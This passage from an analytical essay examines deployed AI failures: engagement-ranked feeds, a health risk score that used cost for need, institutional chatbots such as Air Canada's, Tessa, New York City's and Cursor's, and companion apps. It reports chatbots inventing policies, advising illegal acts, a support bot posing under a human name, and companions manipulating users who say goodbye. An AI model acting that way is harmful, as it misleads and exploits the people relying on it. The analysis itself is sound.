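Experiments on users can test the first loop much better than the second. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked about 800 Twitter users to rate posts from two versions of their own feed, one ranked by engagement and one with the newest posts first. The engagement-ranked feed contained more emotional posts hostile to political opponents, and users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. They didn't prefer the political posts the ranking had picked. Users rated posts as they read them, so the study couldn't show how long the feelings lasted.

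Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) looked for longer-term effects in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* Working with Meta, they sampled about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users and gave a random share of them a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political posts and more material from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their political attitudes and feelings about the other party didn't measurably change.

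Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that could reorder people's feeds on X without the company's help (*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, 2025). For ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, it moved antidemocratic and hostile partisan posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 users. Moving the posts down warmed users' feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and moving them up cooled those feelings by about the same amount.

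Gauthier and colleagues ran another experiment on X, which lasted seven weeks and is summarised in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026). They randomly assigned active users to the platform's own ranking or a chronological feed. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch affected how people felt about the opposing party.

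These results conflict on whether a feed can change hostility between parties. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in ten days, while the two longer experiments found none. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the hostile posts, whereas the longer experiments replaced the whole ranking, which changed many things at once. In 2020 the chronological feed removed some uncivil posts but added political and untrustworthy ones, and these effects may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues also measured feelings close to the time of exposure, and nobody knows whether a two-point shift would grow, persist or fade over a year.

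The one-way result from X suggests another explanation for the null result of 2020. Most of the Facebook and Instagram users had spent years with ranked feeds before the experiment removed the ranking. If ranking leads people to follow new accounts or settle into new opinions, removing it for three months may not undo that. The null result is therefore poor evidence that ranking had no effect when it was introduced. Facebook also took dozens of special measures around the election to limit the reach of certain content, as Narayanan notes, so the ranked feed in the experiment may have shown less of that content than the ordinary one.

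Short experiments can also mislead because the effect of a feed change varies from month to month. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* estimates that a chronological feed would have lowered engagement by 1.5 retweets per user on average, but raised it in about a third of the months. A company that ran its test in one of those months would wrongly conclude that a chronological feed increases engagement overall.

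A larger field experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), compared the platforms' default rankings with five alternatives. The researchers recruited 9,386 users between July and October 2024 and fixed ten main outcomes in advance, including polarization, mental health and engagement. Four of the alternatives aimed to reduce polarization, and the fifth added news. The paper reports that a platform can reduce polarization without losing engagement. If that is right, companies can change their formulas more freely than Facebook's managers seem to have believed in 2020.

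None of these experiments can measure the second loop properly. They change the feeds of a few thousand people while publishers keep writing for everybody else, so users in both groups read posts written to succeed under the existing formula. If engagement ranking has made political writing nastier in general, comparing the groups won't show it. Narayanan makes a similar point about companies' own tests, which assume that each user's behaviour is independent of everyone else's, and that assumption fails when the harm is to a whole society.

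### The trials over addictive design

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who had used YouTube since the age of six and Instagram since nine. Duffy (2026), in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, reports that the jury found the companies had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous, and failed to warn of it. The jurors assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and awarded $3 million in compensation. *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that they awarded another $3 million in punitive damages.

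Both companies disputed the verdict. A Google spokesman said the case was based on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which he described as a streaming platform, not a social media site. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). More than 1,500 similar cases were pending when the jury decided this one, and the first of hundreds of cases brought by school districts and state attorneys general was due for trial later in 2026.

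The plaintiff blamed autoplay and constant notifications as well as recommendation algorithms, and the jury didn't have to decide how much harm each had done. A company could set every weight in its ranking formula sensibly and still lose such a case because of its notifications. A New Mexico verdict against Meta the day before had even less to do with ranking. It concerned consumer protection law and the company's failure to protect children from sexual predators.

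### A poor goal or a poor formula

There are two plausible explanations for the failure of engagement ranking. One is that the models predicted behaviour well enough, but the companies used the predictions for a poor business goal, holding people's attention to sell it to advertisers. The other is that the companies wanted something worthwhile but misspecified it in the ranking formula. A company that learns of the problem should be glad to fix it if the fault is in the formula, but will resist any fix that reduces engagement if the fault is in the goal.

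By the counterfactual test, the models were not at fault under either diagnosis. When Facebook changed how it used the predictions for civic and health posts, less false content spread. A better model with the old ranking weights would probably have made things worse, because it would have more reliably identified the posts that start arguments. The context was therefore at fault, but only partly in the first loop, where users' behaviour also feeds back into the model's training.

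Misspecification explains the launch of MSI quite well. Facebook announced a worthwhile aim and accepted that people would spend less time on the site. The formula favoured friends and family, which Narayanan interprets as an attempt to resist the logic of engagement, but it also rewarded the comments and reshares that outrage attracted. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, which is why the company employs a team to catch them.

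The same explanation fits the later decisions much less well. By April 2019 Facebook's researchers had reported what the parties told them, and a year later Zuckerberg still made a broader repair conditional on how much it would reduce MSI. Narayanan reports that in early 2021 Facebook trained a model to recognise posts that users considered "bad for the world". Demoting those posts worked but led people to open the app less often, so the company used a weaker version. When managers keep a formula because it serves the business, they are no longer making a mistake in writing down what they want. According to another Knight Institute essay, companies tune their feeds to be good for advertisers first and users second, which fits these later decisions better than it fits the original announcement.

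YouTube's case is closer to one where the goal was poor from the start. The company wanted people to watch more, and they did. But it also believed that people who watched more were happier, so watch time was partly a proxy for happiness, which the company should have checked.

Even a company with good intentions would have trouble writing a better ranking formula. Milli and colleagues tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced angry and partisan material, but users may also have seen more posts that agreed with them. Some people enjoy election misinformation, so asking users what they like won't reveal every harm to others.

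### Which decompositions would have helped

None of the nine decompositions existed when YouTube adopted watch time. Only the five accident problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) were available before Facebook launched MSI, and they do cover the fault. The paper's example of an advertising system is a small version of the first loop. Using comments as an easily collected measure of meaningful conversation falls under its heading of scalable oversight.

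That heading also leads to a check. Before giving a comment 30 points, a team could run a trial asking a few thousand users which of their highest-scoring interactions had been worth having. The team would have a reason to do this without foreseeing any scandal, since it had to decide what a comment was worth anyway. Facebook's surveys in the summer of 2018 suggest that users would have reported a problem. But the parties and publishers would have had no reason to change their posts in response to a small trial, so the check would have missed the second loop. The 2016 list meets the first criterion and gets about halfway to meeting the second.

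One of the traps that Selbst and colleagues described in 2019, the ripple effect, closely fits the second loop, and a team checking for it would talk to publishers. Their paper came too late for the launch. By the time of the 2020 decision, Facebook's researchers had already had those conversations, but the company was unwilling to act on them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective draws attention to that problem because it leads people to ask whether a different chief executive, facing the same advertisers and competitors, would have decided differently. It's a good question, but a product team can't answer it with a test before launch.

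The systemic layer in Weidinger and colleagues' 2023 scheme best matches the second loop. The scheme was published five years too late for Facebook but in time for X's new ranking model. A team using it could introduce a new formula in one country first, wait several months for publishers there to adapt, and compare what they write with what publishers elsewhere write.

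## A health-care risk score that used cost for need, 2019

Facebook's staff could change the weights in its ranking formula without retraining a model, but here the doubtful proxy was the quantity the model had learned to predict. American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra primary care appointments and attention from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software that scores patients to find those likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

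*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) reported that one of the largest of these tools gave Black patients the same scores as considerably healthier White patients. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the tool as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group.

### Why the developer predicted cost

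It's hard to work out who would gain most from a care programme, because that means estimating how each patient would fare with and without it. Health systems simplify the problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The developer then has to predict future need, but insurance records have no column for need. Impact Pro's developer instead used each patient's total medical spending in the following year as the target, or label.

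There were good reasons to use cost as a measure of need. Sick people generally cost more to treat, insurers already record what they pay, and the programmes exist partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged the ten most widely used tools on how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies had built similar tools. Hospitals had a financial motive too, because, according to the Star Tribune, they were signing contracts with insurers that made them bear some of the risk of high costs.

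However, Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management doesn't reduce costs overall. It mainly prevents the crises that send people to hospital, while spending on primary care and help at home rises. A developer could therefore have predicted only emergency and hospital costs, or predicted illness directly.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The tool calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, using age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The researchers had the scores, the claims and the patients' medical records, so they could check how ill the patients were in the year the score was meant to predict.

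The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their scores were at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Based on earlier research, the gap in diabetes severity alone implies a difference of about 30% in the risk of death.

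These figures may understate the gap. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that patients have to see a doctor before anyone can diagnose a chronic condition, and that people with poor access to care see doctors less.

To estimate how the gap affected selection, the researchers simulated a tool without it. They replaced a healthier White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real tool would probably not reach 46.5%, because it would have to predict illness from the previous year's claims, while the simulation used patients' actual illnesses.

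### Why the usual checks found nothing

A common test of a risk score is calibration, which asks whether people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whatever group they belong to. For a score $R$ and an outcome $Y$, the test is

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}].$$

The tool roughly passes if $Y$ is cost, but fails badly if $Y$ is the number of chronic conditions. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year, and care for White patients cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

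Black patients were much sicker on average than White patients, with 1.9 active chronic illnesses each against 1.2. A cruder check that ignored this difference would have been even more reassuring, because it would have made Black patients look over-represented. They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those the tool selected automatically.

The tool can predict costs accurately and still underestimate how ill Black patients are, because hospitals and insurers spend less on them than on equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The gap was $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers suggest several explanations,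 including problems with transport and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients with Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care.

Suppose Ann and Beth have the same four chronic conditions. Ann sees her specialists regularly and will cost $30,900 next year. Beth can't easily get time off work, so she misses appointments and will cost $29,100. A model predicts both figures exactly, and the programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $30,000, so only Ann gets a nurse. An auditor who compares predictions with bills will find no errors, and a more accurate cost model can't help Beth. If each further condition adds $1,800 to a patient's bills, she will have to develop a fifth before her score equals Ann's.

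### What happened when the target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. One target, avoidable cost, was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. For each model, the table describes the patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
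|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The group then accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending, which matters to a hospital that wants to control costs. The choice of target therefore depends partly on what the programme is for, and a hospital that bears the financial risk may disagree with its patients about that.

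Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected very little of the score's bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band would have produced 26.9%.

After their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By the developer's measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the original finding as limited to one algorithm at one medical centre, but the developer's replication largely addresses the concern about a single centre. The researchers and the developer then tried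 a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, and they hoped to include the improvement in a future version.

### Audits and regulation since 2019

New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, the day the study was published, and called on the company to show that the tool didn't discriminate or to stop using it. According to the Star Tribune, UnitedHealth replied that the research had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The company added that the program identified gaps in patients' care, which doctors and health systems could then address.

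Later audits found other doubtful targets. The 2021 playbook by Obermeyer and colleagues, based on work with dozens of organisations, reports that choosing the wrong target causes bias far more often than predicting the right one poorly. For example, many emergency departments decide whom to see first using an index based partly on how many resources a patient is likely to use. At one medical centre, this index was much better at catching critical conditions in White patients than in Black patients. Clinics also predict missed appointments from patients' earlier missed appointments, without separating patients who chose not to come from those who couldn't get there.

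We can't use the playbook to estimate how common the problem is in health care generally, because organisations that suspect they have a problem may be more likely to ask for help. Chicago Booth's *Holding algorithmic bias at bay* quotes the director of the university centre behind the work as saying "people came to us".

A proposal published by Brookings would have regulators check whether an algorithm predicts its ideal target accurately and equitably. They could do this using the scores and patients' outcomes, without seeing the code or forcing companies to reveal trade secrets. New York's insurance regulator adopted a testing requirement in July 2024. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* reports that insurers must assess outside data and AI systems for unfair discrimination and look for a less biased alternative if they find a disproportionate effect. But this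 guidance covers underwriting and pricing, while Impact Pro selected patients for extra care.

Hospitals have had plenty of advice on algorithmic bias but no standard test for it. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* recommends that they promote equity at every stage of an algorithm's life and involve patients, but it isn't legally binding. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) notes that researchers still had no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking deployed models.

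### An ordinary error of objective?

One could argue that this case is an outer alignment failure and has nothing to do with context, because the developer misspecified the objective. The target is part of training, and the developer had to retrain the model to change it. The playbook by Obermeyer and colleagues seems to support this view when it compares algorithms to a genie who hears "I want to be rich" and starts calling the man Rich.

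The objection is right about where the error was, but whether cost was a bad target depended on facts outside the model. If Black and White patients with the same illnesses had received the same care, the same objective would have produced little or no racial gap. Nobody could have learned that care was unequal by reading the objective or measuring how well the model met it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists, compliance teams and clinicians may each have lacked the knowledge to spot the problem.

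Anyone with the scores and the diagnoses could have compared them by race, and the developer's replication shows that it had the necessary data. But it also needed a reason to make the comparison, which required some knowledge of how people get care. This knowledge wasn't rare, since researchers had known for at least two decades that less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients.

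The result of the counterfactual test is mixed. Changing the target removed most of the gap. Keeping the score but choosing the sickest patients within each band would also have helped, and using the score only to forecast budgets would have avoided the harm. UnitedHealth's defence would be stronger if it had sold the tool only for forecasting, but according to Obermeyer and colleagues, the tool's stated goal was to predict complex health needs so that programmes could target them. The developer therefore chose an objective that didn't suit the tool's stated purpose, and unequal access to care turned that mistake into a racial disparity.

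### Measurement bias and the verdict

Nine months before the study appeared, Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, had sorted sources of harm by the stage at which they enter the making or use of a model. One of their six categories was measurement bias, which arises when the features or labels in the data are distorted proxies for what people want to measure. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, added a seventh category and gave three ways that measurement bias can occur:

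- The proxy may be too simple, as when a college uses grades to represent a student's success.
- The method of measurement may differ between groups. If a company monitors one factory more closely than another, it will record more errors there.
- The accuracy of measurement may differ between groups, as when doctors miss a disease more often in some patients than in others.

Spending is too simple a measure of need, and it also understates Black patients' need compared with that of equally ill White patients. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. Suresh and Guttag describe a hiring model that was trained on human ratings and undervalues women. Adding more women to the data doesn't improve it. With more Black patients in its data, a cost model would estimate more precisely how little hospitals spend on them.

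The framework also has a category, deployment bias, for cases where people use a model on a problem it wasn't designed for. If we accept UnitedHealth's account of what the tool was designed to do, the failure belongs in that category, and the hospital bears more of the blame.

None of the decompositions discussed so far could have guided the original choice of target, because the earliest dates from 2016 and the hospital was already using the scores by 2013. They could still have helped the developer and the hospitals using the tool in 2019. Among the five accident problems of 2016, the fault fits under scalable oversight, because cost stands in for something harder to measure. A team using that heading might have compared cost with illness in a sample of patients. But the two are highly correlated overall, so the team would probably have approved the tool.

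Measurement bias leads to a better check, which is whether the proxy works differently for different groups. The 2019 version by Suresh and Guttag mentions prescribed pain medication as a proxy for a patient's pain, which is almost the same mistake. A team that applied this example to the risk score would plot illness against score separately for each race and see the gap. The check would also pass a tool whose scores reflected illness equally well in every group. For the tool's continued use in 2019, measurement bias therefore meets both criteria. However, it doesn't specify which groups to compare, and a team that knew nothing about access to care might have compared only men with women.

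## Chatbots answering for institutions, 2022 to 2026

Doctors could overrule the health-care risk score, even if they corrected very little of its bias. A chatbot on an institution's website usually answers the public without anyone checking its answers first, and people have good reason to treat those answers as the institution's own.

Suppose a model gets 3% of refund questions wrong, or 30 in every 1,000. If staff review its drafts and catch four errors in five, 6 wrong answers reach customers, compared with all 30 if the model replies directly. Customers are also unlikely to spot the errors, because they would normally check a company's policy by asking the company.

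How much harm the errors do depends on three choices by the deployer: what role the chatbot has, such as drafting replies or sending them; what the deployer claims about the answers; and how easily people can reach staff who can correct a mistake.

### Air Canada's refund policy

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a ruling by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight. According to the website's chatbot, people who had already travelled could still get the reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out applications after travel.

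Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund. It told the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

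Rivers found that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its policy. He held that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. He said customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another, and Air Canada hadn't explained why they should have to double-check. He awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The fares and taxes he lists give damages of C$670.88, but he made two C$10 arithmetic errors that each lowered the total.

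Moffatt did speak to a human on the day of the chat. An Air Canada employee said by telephone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that either of them mentioned applying for it after the trip. Being able to call an employee doesn't help customers correct a mistake they have no reason to suspect.

The legal scholar Steve Hedley cautioned that the Moffatt ruling was a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*), though he expected many similar disputes. In February 2026, someone asked a British legal advice forum on Reddit what to do about a chatbot that had invented an 80% discount for a customer, who then ordered more than £8,000 of goods. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* cites the post and argues that courts should treat such promises under the existing law on how businesses act through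 agents. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, for example, a promise can bind a business if the person who made it seemed entitled to make it. The anonymous post is weak evidence of what happened. The customer would also have a harder case than Moffatt, since an 80% discount looks much more like a mistake than a 90-day refund window.

### An eating-disorder chatbot with a new job

The false answer cost Moffatt a few hundred dollars. The chatbot Tessa gave advice that could have made people seriously ill, even though the advice wasn't false.

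Psychologists built the chatbot Tessa with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit, to help prevent eating disorders. Its replies were prewritten. In *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), researchers randomly assigned 700 women at high risk to the chatbot or a waiting list. After six months, worries about weight and shape had fallen by about a fifth of a standard deviation more in the chatbot group, whose odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were about twice as high. The chatbot made no difference to depression or anxiety.

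Even prewritten replies needed a lot of correction. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that asked users when they had felt best about their bodies. One user replied that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones, and the chatbot congratulated her on recognising a moment of confidence. Seven reviewers read the transcripts every month and rewrote replies like this one. After March 2020 they found only minor errors in another 26,305 lines of users' comments. Six months of reading took them at most 60 hours in total.

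In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a generative AI feature that composed new answers. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass's chief executive said the change was part of NEDA's contract, but NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would never have approved it.

In March 2023 Thompson told volunteers that NEDA would close its helpline and "begin to pivot" to automated help, including Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, tried the chatbot that May. It recommended losing one or two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA took Tessa down within a day of receiving her screenshots. Thompson later said that the decisions about the helpline and the chatbot had been separate and that NEDA had never meant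 to suggest Tessa could replace human contact.

The advice was dangerous because of who was likely to ask for it, though, as Maxwell pointed out, it might sound harmless to most people. Among the women they screened, Chan and colleagues had excluded those who screened positive for an eating disorder and given them details of NEDA's helpline. The trial therefore supported a scripted tool for women who were at risk but not yet ill. By May 2023 the tool could write its own answers, and NEDA was promoting it while closing the helpline. Keeping the old script or limiting what the new feature could discuss would probably have prevented the calorie advice.

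An earlier warning came in October 2022, when the head of another eating-disorder charity reported that Tessa was telling users to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Cass said this text came from the script, but one of Tessa's designers denied that her team had written it. If Cass was right, generative AI did not produce all the bad advice. Other organisations still use scripted chatbots, and *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates one in public use.

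### New York City's "trusted information"

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners that ran on Microsoft's AI service. A press release promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". In March 2024, reporters tested it with questions an owner might ask and published the results in The Markup as *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024). It answered that employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in the city, with rare exceptions for vouchers. The chatbot also got the minimum wage wrong.

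City officials knew about Moffatt's case. At a panel that March, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, said of the Air Canada error, "That can't happen to government." A contractor on the project told the same panel that Kim's team always asked, "How do we get to yes?" (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, 2024).

After the investigation, the city kept the chatbot online but called it "a beta product" and told users to double-check its answers and not treat them as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. Rivers had said that airline customers shouldn't have to double-check a chatbot's answers. His ruling doesn't bind New York, and Air Canada's chatbot may not have carried a similar warning, but in both cases a chatbot is of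 little use to people who have to look up every answer elsewhere on the website.

The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would accept. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to an update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The reporters' tests show that the chatbot gave wrong answers, but not how many businesses followed them.

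### A support agent called Sam

Unlike New York, Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, did not tell customers that a chatbot was answering them. In April 2025 customers found that switching between devices logged them out. When they emailed support, they received a reply signed "Sam" saying that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that there was no such policy and that Sam was a bot. Some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

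Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised on Reddit. In posts quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, he said Cursor used AI replies as "the first filter for email support" and would now label them. The real cause of the logouts was a timing bug on slow connections.

At most software companies, customers email support to reach a human. Cursor had a bot answer those emails under a human name, so customers who thought they had already reached a person had little reason to look for one. They got a correction only after they complained in public. Cursor also didn't yet know what was causing the logouts, so no help page could have supplied the right answer, and the bot should have passed the question to an engineer.

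### Did these systems simply not work?

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that deployed AI systems often don't work, and that scholars, journalists and policymakers pay too little attention to this. People often debate whether a system is ethical or has the right values without asking whether it does its job. Raji and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of these failures from case studies. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces part of it, including engineering failures, such as missing safety features, and communication failures, such as overstated capabilities.

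New York's chatbot fits this argument well, because it gave businesses the wrong minimum wage, and recognizing that as a failure doesn't require a theory of values. The city also overstated what the chatbot could do, so poor communication was part of the failure.

The argument fits Tessa and Cursor less neatly because whether a system works depends on the job it is given. The scripted version of Tessa did its original job, and Cursor's bot may have answered most emails correctly. A bot that gets 97% of answers right could be an excellent drafting tool and still be a bad choice for giving customers final answers about refunds. The model or script produces the false statements, but the deployer arranges for people to rely on them.

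The interim report warns of "overreliance" on AI systems, a term that puts too much blame on users in these cases. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, as the tribunal found, and was unlike the emotional reliance some people develop on companion chatbots. Air Canada had put the answer on its own website, where customers go to find out its rules.

### Would better models end the problem?

A better model would probably have fixed most of New York's errors, because the city had published the correct rules. It might also have told Cursor's customers that it had no explanation for the logouts. But it might not have helped Moffatt, because a person may have written the chatbot's wrong answer in advance, and the remedy would then have been to correct the text. Air Canada never told the tribunal how the chatbot worked, though Goldman quotes a security executive who groups the case with AI "hallucinations",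 meaning fluent statements with no basis in fact. Tessa might have given better advice if its model had recognised who was asking, but Cass could have prevented the bad advice without such a model.

We can't say how far better models have reduced the problem without knowing how often current service bots give real customers wrong answers. Companies' success figures can measure something else. *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025) reports Truell's claim that AI handles 80% of employees' support tickets. A handled ticket may not have been answered correctly, and these tickets come from Cursor's employees, who know the company better than its customers do.

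Even a large fall in the error rate may not reduce the number of people harmed. If a company cuts errors from 5% to 1% and then lets the bot answer ten times as many questions, twice as many people get wrong answers. They may also be less likely to check, because the bot is usually right. But the human staff it replaces may have made more mistakes than the bot does. A fair comparison would count the uncorrected errors under each arrangement and weigh the harm each one causes.

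### Testing the answers before the public does

Raji and colleagues published their taxonomy in June 2022, five months before Moffatt's chat, so it meets the first criterion in all four cases. It also leads to an obvious check, in which someone who knows the rules marks the system's answers to questions that its users will ask. In New York a handful of questions about tips, cash and rent would have been enough. Maxwell needed only one short conversation with Tessa. At Air Canada the check would have worked if the testers had compared the chatbot's answers on fares with the airline's own pages. Good products would also pass the check, including the scripted Tessa once its designers had revised it.

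The taxonomy deserves only modest credit for this, since testing products before launch is a much older practice than writing about AI functionality. The taxonomy would have been most useful in New York, where officials talked about trust but apparently hadn't established whether the chatbot could state the city's basic rules correctly.

Of the earlier decompositions, the 2018 division into specification, robustness and assurance helps most after launch, because a team that took assurance seriously would read transcripts, as Tessa's designers did. The portability trap that Selbst and colleagues described in 2019 fits the change in Tessa's role, and might have led NEDA to ask whether a trial on women without eating disorders applied to helpline callers. The division into outer and inner alignment covers neither the role nor the claims. The human-interaction layer of the 2023 evaluation scheme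 covers both, but it came too late for Air Canada and Tessa.

Cursor's error is the hardest to catch in advance, because testers who checked answers against the company's policies would have had no reason to ask about a bug that nobody had found. To catch it, they would have needed to include questions with no documented answer and count how often the bot passed those questions to a person. A team looking under the heading of missing safety features could think of that test, but the heading alone doesn't suggest it.

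## Companion chatbots, 2023 to 2026

The service chatbots did harm by giving wrong answers to people who wanted information. People talk to companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, for friendship, romance or emotional support, often with the same character for months. A companion chatbot can do harm without saying anything false, for instance by taking up evenings that a lonely teenager might otherwise have spent with friends.

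Some people use these products for hours a day. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports figures from a court filing by a group of US states. Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on the platform. Of its more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million belonged to people who registered with an age under 18.

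### The parts of a companion

A model can play almost any character, so someone has to describe the one it should play. On Character.AI, users do this by choosing a name, a voice, a description and an opening greeting, as Dent (2026) explains in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. Apps of this kind send the description to the model along with the user's messages.

Memory also comes from the app. A trained model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so the app saves old messages, or a summary of them, and adds them to new conversations. A companion can ask on Wednesday how Tuesday's exam went because the app has added the user's earlier mention of the exam to the conversation. A model produces text only when a program runs it, so for a companion to write first, the company's software also has to schedule a request to the model, perhaps after the user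 has been away for a day, and send the result to the user's phone.

The company also decides how to check users' ages and what to charge for. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) notes that many of these apps make money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases. All three bring in more when users stay longer.

Persona, memory, unprompted messages, age checks and pricing are outside the model, and a company can change any of them without retraining it. Some companions also resist when a user tries to leave, and the cause is harder to identify. It could be training, the company's standing instructions, or a user's request for a jealous boyfriend.

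### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers ran this test 200 times per app and judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies | Carried advertising |
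|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

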